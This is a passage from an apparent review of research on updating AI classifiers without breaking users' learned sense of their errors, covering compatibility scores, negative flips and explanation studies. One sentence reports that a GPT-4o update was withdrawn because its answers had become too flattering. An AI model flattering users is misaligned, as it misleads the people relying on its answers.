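| Classifier and what the doctor knows | Outputs accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, errors known | 950 right | 3,800 |
| Update, doctor unaware of the change | 930 right, 20 wrong | 3,400 |
| Update, doctor knows only that all errors are among the elderly | 980 right, 20 wrong | 3,600 |
| Update, doctor knows which elderly patients it gets wrong | 980 right | 3,920 |

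A doctor who is unaware of the new errors loses 400 points per 1,000 patients, and one who has fully learned them gains 120. If learning them takes 300 patients, the doctor loses 120 points in that time and needs another 1,000 patients to make up the loss.

In the third row, the doctor knows only that the update's errors are among the elderly. The update is right for 180 of the 200 elderly patients, or 90 percent, which is above the 80 percent needed to make accepting its scores worthwhile. The doctor should therefore accept every score. But until the doctor can tell which elderly patients the update gets wrong, they will do worse with it than with the old classifier, even though the update is more accurate.

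### Compatible updates

In software, an update is backward compatible if programs written for the old version still work with the new one. Bansal and colleagues applied the idea to users' mental models. Let h₁ be the old model and h₂ the update. Let m(x) be true if the user trusts the AI on input x, and A(x, u) be true if u is the right action for x. The update is locally compatible with that user's mental model if, for every x,

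[m(x) and A(x, h₁(x))] ⇒ A(x, h₂(x)).

In words, wherever the user trusted the old model and it was right, the new one is right too. The update is globally compatible if, for every x,

A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x)),

which means that it makes no new errors at all. A globally compatible update is locally compatible for every user, whatever they believe. The reverse does not hold. A colleague who always checks elderly patients' scores would come to no harm from the update in the example, so it is locally compatible for the colleague but not for the doctor.

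Developers with many users can seldom track what each one believes, and few updates make no new errors. Bansal and colleagues therefore proposed a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right).

In the example, the score is 930/950, or about 0.98. This is the lowest score an update with 20 errors could get here, because all of its errors are new. The highest is 1, if all 20 fall among the 50 patients the old classifier got wrong. An update whose errors were unrelated to the old ones would also score about 0.98, since it would be right for 98 percent of any group of patients. With models this accurate, a score means little unless it is compared with the range of possible scores. By Bansal and colleagues' formula, the score is 0 only if the update fails on every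 case the old model got right, although they write that it is 0 if all the errors are new.

The score also counts all new errors equally. Twenty new errors among patients the doctor already checks would give the same 0.98 but do no harm. The score also leaves out the 50 corrected cases, which the doctor still checks unnecessarily.

### An update in the middle of the game

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the full version of the same work, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how compatibility affects people working with an AI. They used the assembly-line game with 150 boxes. At the 75th box, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent. The rule behind its errors stayed the same for one group of players and grew from two features to three for the other two groups. The compatible version narrowed the rule, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so Marvin made no new errors.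 The incompatible version made Marvin fail on boxes it used to get right.

Players with the incompatible update had a more accurate Marvin than players with no update, but they did worse. Players with the compatible update did better. Bansal and colleagues describe scores rising as players learned the first rule, levelling off, dropping at the update and levelling off again.

The payoffs help explain this result. Suppose 20 of every 100 boxes are blue squares, and a player who knows the rule computes those and accepts the recommendations for the rest, earning 320 cents. After the compatible update, a player who notices nothing still earns 320 cents, and could earn at most 340 by learning the narrower rule. If the incompatible update moves all 15 errors to other boxes, a player who notices nothing accepts 65 correct and 15 wrong recommendations and earns 20 cents. With a penalty of 4 cents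 instead of 16, the same player would earn 200. The harm from an incompatible update therefore depends heavily on the penalty for a mistake.

Scores could have risen after the compatible update even if players hadn't refined their rule. Someone who had never found the first rule and accepted everything would go from zero to 100 cents per 100 boxes just because Marvin erred less often. The drop after the incompatible update is stronger evidence about players' rules, since Marvin's higher accuracy should have raised scores. The drop would probably last longer in a hospital, where feedback is slower.

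### Training a model to keep its successes

Ordinary training does nothing to keep an updated model right on the cases the old model got right. To measure how many of these cases the new model gets wrong, Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples, trained new ones on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They used records of repeat offending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The ROC score in the table is the share of pairs with one case of each outcome that a classifier ranks in the right order, so 0.5 is chance.

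| Data | Type of classifier | ROC before | ROC after | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat offending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Hospital deaths | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Repeat offending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Hospital deaths | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

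Updating a simple model for predicting hospital deaths raised its ROC score from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new version got wrong 60 percent of the cases that the old one had got right.

That model may not have been more accurate, which is what matters to a doctor who gets a yes-or-no answer. If the old model was right in a share a of cases, the new one can be right in at most 0.4a of them plus all of the remaining 1 − a, for a total of 1 − 0.6a. This is more than a only if a is below 0.625. So unless the old model was wrong in more than three out of eight cases, the new one gave at least as many wrong answers, even though it ranked patients better. The other scores leave more room for a gain in accuracy. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is also a much bigger change than most updates, so a routine retraining might do less damage.

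To make updates more compatible, Bansal and colleagues changed what training penalizes. A classifier normally learns by reducing a loss, L, which is large when it gives the right answer a low probability. They added a second term, called dissonance:

L_c = L + λ·D,

where D equals L for cases the old model got right and zero for all others. If λ is 1, those cases count double, so training tries harder not to lose them.

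Counting whole errors instead of probabilities makes the effect easier to see. The update in the doctor's example removes 50 errors and adds 20, so it would score better than the old classifier in ordinary training. With dissonance, each new error counts 1 + λ times, so the update scores better only if 20 × (1 + λ) is less than 50, that is, if λ is below 1.5. A larger λ would steer training towards a classifier that fixes fewer old errors but makes fewer new ones.

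In the tests, the first improvements in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, but high compatibility could reduce it a good deal. Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers can at least make those first improvements. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, either on all examples or only on those the old model got right. Both methods did worse than the plain penalty on all three datasets, because the new model learned the weaker old model's unreliable confidence.

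Both the score and the penalty require someone to know the right answers. Hatherley points out that in medicine these are sometimes unavailable. Doctors have no universally accepted definition or test for sepsis, for example, so a developer could not reliably say which of a sepsis model's answers an update had changed from right to wrong.

### Negative flips

Later work mostly uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and it uses a slightly different measure. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips. This rate equals the old model's accuracy times 1 − C. In the doctor's example, it is 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent.

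A more accurate model makes fewer errors of any kind, so its negative flip rate is bound to be low. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore also measures the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. For the doctor's classifier, all 20 errors are negative flips, so that share is 100 percent, which is a much better warning than 2 percent or 0.98.

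Some negative flips happen by chance. Training starts from random settings and takes the data in a random order, so two models trained in the same way can fail on different cases. Other flips come from differences between the versions, such as their design or training data. *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion* (2023) found that combining several new models' predictions by vote reduces negative flips, but that adding more models soon stops helping, probably because voting mainly removes the flips due to chance. Higher accuracy did not necessarily mean fewer negative flips. For updates that change only the data, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) tested a simple remedy in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*. They blended the old model's weights with the new one's, which reduced negative flips while keeping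 the new model's better accuracy.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) measured negative flips in language models by training successive versions of openly available models further on the same task, in the same way, and comparing their answers. The table gives the results for the step from Llama 1 to Llama 2, with compatibility scores calculated from the paper's numbers.

| Task | Llama 1 right | Llama 2 right | Negative flips | Compatibility |
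|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 0.86 |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 74.9% | 74.8% | 11.6% | 0.85 |
| School mathematics | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 0.65 |

In the first two tasks, accuracy barely changed, but more than one answer in ten went from right to wrong and about as many went from wrong to right. In mathematics, Llama 2 solved many more problems than Llama 1 but failed on about a third of those Llama 1 had solved, so a user who expected it to solve all the same problems would have been wrong about a third of them. Current models make few mistakes on questions this easy, so few answers can go from right to wrong there, but it can still happen on any task they often get wrong.

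To reduce the flips, Echterhoff and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on top of the new model. During training, the adapted model learns to match the new model on each token (a word or part of a word) it predicts correctly, and the old model on each token it gets wrong. On the language understanding task, this cut negative flips by 40 percent, from 10.3 to 6.1 percent.

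Much of that reduction came from the model making fewer errors overall, as the adapter raised its accuracy from 72.9 to 79.5 percent. Negative flips fell from 38 to 30 percent of its errors. Even if they had stayed at 38 percent of errors, the flip rate would have dropped to 7.8 percent. The method worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. For one pair of smaller models, Phi 1.5 and Phi 2, it slightly increased the flips on this task.

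Negative flips are harder to define for longer answers. For summaries of conversations, Echterhoff and colleagues counted a flip whenever the new model's summary shared fewer words with a reference summary than the old model's did. By that count, 49 percent of summaries got worse between Llama 1 and Llama 2, while the average score hardly changed. Many of those differences may be too small for a reader to care about.

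Echterhoff and colleagues also think an updated model should repeat the old model's mistakes where it cannot correct them, because users may have found ways to cope with them. They did not test this with users.

Chatbot users have seen more obvious changes. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because its answers had become too flattering. In August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then brought the old model back for paying users after many complained. These changes affected the manner of the answers, which people can notice in any conversation. It is harder to notice that a chatbot now gets a kind of tax question wrong that it used to get right. Changes can also come from outside the model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) describes how the programming interface for the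 image generator DALL-E 3 had GPT-4 rewrite each request by default, without showing the user. A developer could alter the results by changing that step, even if the image model and the user's wording stayed the same.

### What users notice

People may not realize that an AI has changed even when the change is large. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to identify portraits from the American Civil War with the help of face recognition. For each of eight searches, the program used either a 2017 model or a much better one from 2021. Participants then judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

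Participants were right about whether the model had changed 49 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing. They reported a change in 57 percent of cases where the model had changed and in 62 percent where it had not. Yet the old model returned 378 possible matches on average and the new one only 20. Most searches were for a different portrait, so participants could easily have attributed such differences to the photo.

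Even so, they rated the new model as more accurate and scrolled through fewer results. People can thus respond to a better model without knowing they have one. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement in team performance minimal, because participants recognized 63 percent of the correct matches with the new model and 56 percent with the old. But these figures include only matches that the model had already found. In a separate test, the new model found 76 percent of all matches and the old one found 54 percent. Multiplying each model's two percentages suggests that people and model together found roughly 48 percent of all matches with the new model and 30 percent with the old, which is a large improvement.

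An update can also change an AI's explanations. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) kept an AI's recommendations the same but changed its explanations halfway through. Participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would repay their loans. They noticed the new explanations, but there was no reliable sign of a change in how often they followed the advice. In the loan task, where people had some knowledge of their own, their stated trust and satisfaction depended on whether the new explanations fitted that knowledge better or worse than the old ones. If users judge an AI by how well its explanations fit what they already know, an update that moves its errors but gives more familiar reasons could make them trust it more.

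There is far more evidence about how models change than about how the changes affect users. Echterhoff and colleagues alone compared four pairs of models on four tasks. Among the experiments with people, only the assembly-line game measured what happens when someone has learned where an AI fails and the errors then move. The face-recognition participants had used each model for only a few searches, so they knew little about where it failed, and Wang and Yin deliberately left the errors where they were. None of these experiments followed people at work through a change of language model. Evidence of harm outside the laboratory comes mainly from single reports. Mohanty and colleagues, for example, cite one of a Tesla that swerved towards a median after a software update in 2023.

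### Telling users, retraining them or keeping the old version

Instead of making an update compatible, developers can tell users what has changed. Hatherley suggests update cards, short notes that list changes in a model's accuracy, limitations and error boundary. They would be hard to maintain for a model that changes every other day, and busy users might not be able to give them enough attention. Hatherley also doubts that general information would help in a particular case. The doctor's example supports this, since a card that listed only "more errors among elderly patients" would not justify overriding a single score. To be useful, the card would have to describe a group narrow enough that the updated model is wrong for more than one in five of its patients.

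Showing users examples of the change may work better than describing it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people train a simulated agent that moves around a board, collects coloured balls and avoids lava. Participants corrected its moves, and after each of five rounds the program offered them a new version, which they knew might be worse. Some watched both versions play the board they had just corrected, while others watched them play a board chosen because the versions' scores differed most on it.

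When the new version was worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw the familiar board made the right choice only 42 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for those who saw the board with the biggest difference. People who saw the familiar board therefore accepted most of the harmful updates. Yet they were as satisfied as the others with what they had been shown, and felt more strongly that it helped them see the effect of their corrections.

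These participants had to decide which version was better overall, which is easier than learning where each one fails. The program also needed the true scores to find the most revealing board, and a developer with those scores would know if an update was worse overall and could choose not to release it. The method seems more useful for updates that are better overall but worse in places, because a developer could pick out the negative flips and show them to users.

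Bansal and colleagues see practical obstacles to retraining users. Experts won't take a new course after every update, an update may change more than anyone can relearn, and developers often can't summarize the changes in terms people understand. A compatible update leaves less to teach, so they regard compatible updates and user retraining as complementary. Teaching users a model's errors would be even harder if each hospital retrained its own copy of the model. As Hatherley notes, the copies can come to give different answers for the same patient, so a doctor who works at two hospitals would have to learn two sets of errors.

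Keeping the old version available lets users continue with errors they know. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues asked ten regular users of a Civil War photo website to try both face-recognition models on ten photos each. They preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. One participant found a match with the old model that the new one had missed. But after two weeks of switching between the models, the users still had no shared or accurate idea of how the two differed. Some thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time, and one thought the new model could read writing on the photos.

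Comparing two versions can also help a user who knows nothing about either one's errors. In the doctor's example, the versions disagree on 70 patients, the 50 that the update corrected and the 20 that only the new version gets wrong. A doctor who checked only those 70 would again make every decision correctly. This works because the two versions are never wrong about the same patient, which is unusual. Llama 1 and Llama 2 were both wrong on about 17 percent of the language understanding questions, and comparing them would not have revealed the errors where they gave the same wrong answer. Running two large language models at once is also often impractical because of their size.

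A model's errors can also move without an update. If a hospital changes how it records laboratory results, or a new group of patients moves into the area, an unchanged classifier can start to fail on the kinds of patients it used to classify correctly. The doctor then faces the same problem as after an incompatible update, but has no release date to prompt a new check.

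## Does knowing how a system works help users find its failures?

An update can undo what users have learned from seeing an AI succeed and fail. Someone who understands how the system works might depend less on having seen its errors, because they could work out where it is likely to fail. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) call this kind of understanding a structural mental model. A functional mental model covers only how to use the system, so someone with a functional model of a computer can write and save a letter but may not know what to do when the computer won't turn on.

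### Soundness and completeness

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) borrowed two terms from logic to distinguish errors in an explanation from omissions. An explanation is sound to the extent that its statements about the system are true, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system.

Suppose a readmission classifier gives a patient two points for each recent emergency visit and one point for a low lymphocyte percentage, and recommends extra care at three points or more. The explanation "Each emergency visit raises the score" is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the lymphocytes and the threshold. The explanation "It recommends extra care for anyone with an emergency visit or a low lymphocyte percentage" covers both measurements and gives an answer for every patient, but it is unsound, because a patient with one visit and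 a normal lymphocyte percentage has only two points, which is below the threshold.

The terms "incomplete" and "unsound" also apply to users' mental models of errors. An over-fitted mental model is incomplete because it misses some failures, and an over-generalised one is unsound because it counts some correct outputs as failures.

A complete list of the classifier's inputs could help a doctor find errors, because it would show what information the classifier doesn't use. A doctor who knows that the score depends only on emergency visits and lymphocytes has reason to doubt a low score for a patient who doesn't take their pills. If the list were incomplete, the doctor couldn't tell whether the classifier doesn't use information about missed pills or the list just omits it.

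### Teaching people how a music recommender works

For their 2012 study, Kulesza and colleagues built an internet radio service called AuPair. Users named an artist, and AuPair played similar music. They could then adjust its choices by rating songs or giving instructions, such as never to play anything from the 1980s. The 62 participants were between 18 and 35, and only one had any background in computer science.

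All the participants had a 15-minute lesson in using AuPair. Thirty of them had another 15 minutes on how it chooses songs. They learned, for example, that it uses a formula to compare artists, which gives more weight to words often used to describe one artist but rarely others. Someone who knows this has a reason to ask for "Merseybeat" instead of "oldies". Everyone then used AuPair on their own for five days.

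The researchers measured understanding with six questions about how to get a certain result, such as more music by artists similar to the Beatles. Participants chose one of four actions for each question, and the surer they were, the more points they gained or lost. The group that had learned how AuPair works scored significantly higher, both right after the lesson and five days later.

Neither group's score changed significantly over the five days, so people learned little about AuPair's reasoning just from using it. But the group that had only learned to use it became more confident that they understood it. Its average confidence rating rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost the same as the other group's 5.3.

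A better understanding of AuPair did not clearly lead to better results. The group with the extra lesson was not significantly more satisfied with its playlists. Participants whose scores improved most during the five days were more likely to find their adjustments worth the effort, and Kulesza and colleagues think their improved understanding helped them adjust AuPair. But the improvement accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in these ratings, and people who got good results may have had more reason to keep learning.

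Some of AuPair's failures had nothing to do with its reasoning, because its library covered about 5,300 artists and lacked music that some participants wanted. The test also measured whether people could correct AuPair, not whether they could predict when it would choose badly. A bad choice is a song that the listener dislikes, so the error boundary differs between listeners.

### Fuller explanations and truer ones

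In the 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness and completeness of written explanations. They built a new recommender that found artists through listeners with similar tastes and then chose songs by a vote among 100 decision trees. Seventeen people, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight recommended songs. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the system had chosen it.

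| Explanations | People | Why the system chose the song | Other information | Mental model scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | 4 | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, a chart of the whole process | Three of the four highest |
| Medium on both | 5 | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 similar listeners, the system's certainty | Mostly near the bottom |
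| Sound but incomplete | 4 | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 similar listeners | Among the lowest |
| Complete but less sound | 4 | A single feature, such as loudness | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, a chart of the whole process | Second-highest average |

Every group also received a full list of the song features the system could use. The score was the number of correct statements a participant made about the system minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

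The group with the soundest and most complete explanations did best, and the highest score was 8.4. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium explanations to work best and the fullest ones to overwhelm people. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. Participants with the more complete explanations named an average of 4.6 features the system did not use, compared with 6.3 for the others. Those who saw the sample of trees were less likely to understand how the system chose artists, perhaps because the trees took up their attention. They looked at the chart of the whole process about half as often as the group that saw a single feature.

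That group found its explanations well worth the effort but trusted them least, and gave the three lowest ratings. One participant could not understand why the system "keeps going back to" loudness. The researchers advise designers who must simplify to give up soundness before completeness. This advice is risky when users need to find failures, since a user who believes that loudness decides everything will misjudge songs where other features matter.

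The study had only four or five people in each group, so it can suggest these patterns but not establish them. Kulesza and colleagues call it qualitative and report no statistical tests. Even if the explanations had made no difference, one of the groups would have taken at least three of the four highest scores about 12 percent of the time. The scoring may also have favoured the sound explanations. Saying that the system followed a single decision tree counted as a mistake, but that is what the medium group's explanation showed, so people could lose points for believing what they had read.

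The sounder explanations were also more complex, because a sample of 100 trees is much harder to read than a single feature. How an explanation presents details may matter as much as how many it includes. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* found that people who saw every detail about a system's training data at once were not consistently better at criticizing the system than people who saw a summary. People who could open the details step by step took in much more, with about the same mental effort as those who read summaries.

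All 17 participants at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they had the full list of features. One had read the list several times and still asked whether the computer knew the lyrics. This is the most useful result for finding failures, and it does not depend on comparing small groups. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, likewise warn that users infer things that an explanation does not state. A doctor could make the same mistake by assuming that a classifier accounts for missed pills, even with a complete list of inputs that does not include them.

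### From the mechanism to the errors

WordBot, an AI that gives one-word hints in a guessing game, shows why even a correct description of how a system works can be a poor guide to its errors. WordBot has access to a database of common knowledge, which includes the facts that Paris is the capital of France and has the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. Yet its hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". There is a Paris in Texas, and Paris is also a genus of plants, but few players would guess the word from these hints.

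*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* concludes that understanding the technology is not enough and that someone also has to study how the system behaves. The researchers knew WordBot's design and training, but they had to analyse its games to learn how often its hints about places were bad.

Knowing what information a system lacks helps users predict its failures more than knowing what information it has. Users who knew that WordBot's training data contained no popular culture could predict that it would give bad hints about films or pop stars. The data did contain facts about Paris, but users could not assume that WordBot would use them.

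The people who played online did not know how WordBot worked. The less successful half gave higher ratings than the better players to the false statements that WordBot adjusts its hints after wrong guesses (4.6 on average, compared with 3.9) and that it remembers earlier rounds (4.4, compared with 3.6). The less successful half also overestimated how often it gives antonyms as hints. But the two halves did not differ significantly in how they rated its knowledge of particular subjects, which is the part of a mental model closest to an error boundary. Familiarity with machine learning or programming did not predict who won, but this is weak evidence about structural mental models because a programmer may know nothing about this particular system.

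Knowing how a system works should help users most when its failures follow directly from its mechanism. Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. In that research, drivers who understood the system's logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to operate it.

### A writing assistant with planted errors

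Rismani and colleagues expected a similar benefit from understanding a writing assistant. They showed each of 48 people one of two videos about a version of CoAuthor, which suggests ways to continue a text. The four-minute video explained how to use CoAuthor. The nine-minute video also explained that a language model produces the suggestions, that the system filters them, and how the user's text and instructions affect the suggestions. Participants then had up to 20 minutes to write a job application letter. Each time they asked for help, they saw five suggestions, and the researchers had the system add a spelling or grammar mistake to two of them.

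The longer video taught people how CoAuthor works. For example, 79 percent of those who watched it knew that the system filters its suggestions, compared with 21 percent of the others. Yet their letters contained more errors. On average, 23 percent of the suggestions they accepted had a planted mistake, compared with 15 percent in the other group. Choosing at random would have resulted in 40 percent, so both groups avoided many of the mistakes. The letters did not differ significantly in relevance, clarity or tone.

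Rismani and colleagues suggest that the longer video made CoAuthor seem more competent, so people trusted it too much. People who watched it rated CoAuthor as easier to use, at 4.38 out of 5 compared with 3.88, but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of ratings they compared. These participants may also have paid more attention to the content of a suggestion than to its grammar. Hearing that the system filters suggestions may have led some of them to assume that it had already removed the bad ones.

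The explanation was sound but seems to have left out the step that caused the errors. CoAuthor sent two suggestions back to the language model with an instruction to add a mistake, but the video's list of topics does not mention errors. The system picked these two suggestions at random, so even people who fully understood the mechanism could not have known which ones to distrust without reading carefully. The experiment therefore tested how well people check an AI's output after learning how it works, not whether they can predict its errors.

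The study is also too small to show how large the harm is or to rule out other causes. The difference in errors between the letters was 0.67 standard deviations, but with 24 people in each group, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 1.25. In an earlier pilot with eight people, the difference was in the opposite direction. Mistakes appeared in 11 percent of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the system worked and 22 percent of those accepted by the others.

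Language ability may also have affected the results. Sixteen of the 24 people who watched the short video were native English speakers, compared with ten of the 24 who watched the long one. When the researchers took native language into account, the difference in accepted mistakes was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.073). The experiment gives no sign that the longer video helped people catch errors, but this adjustment weakens the evidence that it made them worse at it.

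### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as crossbows, and people lowered their ratings after trying to explain how the devices worked. One likely cause is that people who can name a device's main parts feel they also know how the parts work together. People also rarely have to explain complicated things, and it is hard to say what a full explanation would include, so they have little chance to notice what they are missing.

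Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in users of an AI that predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Participants saw 16 loan requests, with colours showing how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Each explanation covered a single prediction, and participants had to work out from these how the AI behaved in general. Forty people took part in video calls with a researcher, and 107 did so alone online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points.

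| Average rating of own understanding | Video calls | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of predicting its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The groups answered an average of 2.85 and 2.66 of the test's eight questions correctly, about one more than they would have by guessing. After seeing their results, the online participants rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

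Chromik and colleagues conclude that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. However, part of the final drop in ratings is a sensible response to a bad test result, and the explanations may still have helped somewhat, since no group took the test without them. The original illusion becomes apparent when people try to explain something, but in this study that step lowered ratings significantly only in the video calls. The online participants spent less time on it, 6.7 minutes on average compared with 10.9, and may not have thought hard enough to notice the gaps in their understanding.

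An explanation can therefore make people trust an AI more without helping them find its errors. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people rated their own understanding at 3.61 on average when they saw only charts of an AI's reasoning, and at 3.96 when they also saw explanations written by a language model. Their trust rose too, and this feeling of understanding accounted for some of the increase. In Chromik and colleagues' study, taking the test did not significantly lower people's confidence in either group. Their confidence fell significantly only when they saw which of their predictions were wrong.

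## Do explanations of single predictions help users foresee errors?

Few users will ever take a lesson on how their AI system works. Local explanations require less effort because each one covers a single output and can appear next to it on the screen. Developers hope that users who have seen enough of these explanations will start to recognize which inputs the system gets wrong.

### From an explanation to a foreseen error

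Suppose each readmission score the doctor sees comes with a list of the facts that raised or lowered it most. To foresee an error from these lists, the doctor has to do four things, and can fail at any of them.

1. See what drove several outputs. For several patients with low scores, few recent emergency visits come first in the list. Most explanation methods only approximate a model's calculations, so the list may be wrong. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can persuade people while misrepresenting the model, and so hide the ways it fails.
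2. Infer a rule. The doctor concludes that patients with few emergency visits get low scores, but other rules may fit the same patients equally well.
3. Apply the rule to a new patient. The doctor expects a low score for someone with no recent visits. This can go wrong if the doctor has forgotten the rule, or if something else about the patient outweighs the visits.
4. Notice that the rule misleads here. This patient always goes to another hospital's emergency department, so the record shows too few visits. The doctor has to know this and think of it at the right moment.

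The explanation can help the doctor predict the model's output, but it can't show whether that output will be wrong, because wrong outputs can be explained in the same way as correct ones. "Few emergency visits" explains a low risk score equally well whether the patient stays well or is back in hospital within a month.

Most of the experiments on classifiers asked people to predict outputs, and only a few tested whether people could predict or correct errors.

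### Predicting what a classifier will answer

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation for two classifiers. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, some of whom took the test twice. Before seeing any explanations, they correctly predicted 63 percent of the classifiers' outputs for reviews and 71 percent for income. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations.

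| Explanation | What it shows | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for the five most important features | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | A condition under which the output nearly always stays the same | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | A similar case that the model has learned from | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | A series of small changes that reverses the output | −1.9 | +5.3 |
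| Composite | All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on income records was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points for altered versions of a known case. Both gains are uncertain because the researchers made 20 such comparisons, and one would be expected to reach significance by chance if no explanation had any effect. But the margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could easily have missed a useful gain.

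If LIME's advantage on income records is real, it may be because the same few features appear in every record. Someone who learns how much education affects the prediction for one person can apply that to the next, whereas a word that decides the prediction for one film review may not occur in another.

One of the reviews shows how inferring a rule can fail. The model classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and according to Anchor, the word "bittersweet" was sufficient for that output. When the researchers changed several words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", the output became negative. Anchor's explanation didn't help predict this, because knowing that a word is sufficient for an output doesn't reveal what happens without it. Participants given the various explanations predicted the new output correctly 7 times out of 13.

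Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger test, with 1,150 people recruited online. They used attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's answer. Participants first studied five images with the classifier's answers. Some participants also saw maps made by one of six methods, and others saw no maps. They all then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps, and repeated the whole procedure twice. The table gives the average share of answers they predicted correctly.

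| Images | No maps | Most helpful of the six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 82% |
| Leaves from two plant families | 75% | 85% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 60% | 60% |

Three of the six methods helped significantly with the huskies and wolves, three helped with the leaves, and none helped with the foxes.

The researchers had trained the husky classifier on biased photographs, so it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, rather than the animal. A map that highlights snow reveals this rule immediately. Someone who knows the rule and can tell a husky from a wolf could also foresee errors, such as the classifier labeling a husky in the snow as a wolf. However, Colin and colleagues scored only predictions of the classifier's output.

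The fox task is closer to what a user of a good classifier faces. Nobody had planted a bias in its classifier, and the researchers chose the two fox species because the classifier often confused them. It had misclassified half of the images. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed because they show which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts did. A map may highlight a fox's ears without showing whether their shape, size or colour mattered. In support of this, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted parts looked alike in both classes. But they had only three sets of images, so anything else peculiar to the fox images would produce the same correlation.

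Explanations can also make users' predictions worse. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) told 150 online workers that a classifier had mislabelled an image and asked them to pick the label it had given from five options. The workers already knew the classifier was wrong, so this again tested whether they could predict its output. In one experiment, workers who saw attribution maps chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for those who saw only the image. In a second, better controlled experiment, the figures were 63 and 73 percent.

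Nearly all of the loss in the second experiment came from images that the classifier had confused with something similar-looking, where participants' accuracy dropped from 84 to 66 percent. The other four options were random labels, so people could usually find the answer by choosing the label that best matched the picture. The maps may have distracted them from this simple method by drawing their attention to details. Shen and Huang also showed five maps at once, and a single map might have reduced accuracy less.

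### Would truer explanations work better?

Sounder explanations might not have improved these weak results. Colin and colleagues found that attribution maps that scored better on a common measure of soundness were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less so. Researchers often measure soundness, which they call faithfulness or correctness, by deleting the parts of the image that the map highlights and checking how much the output changes.

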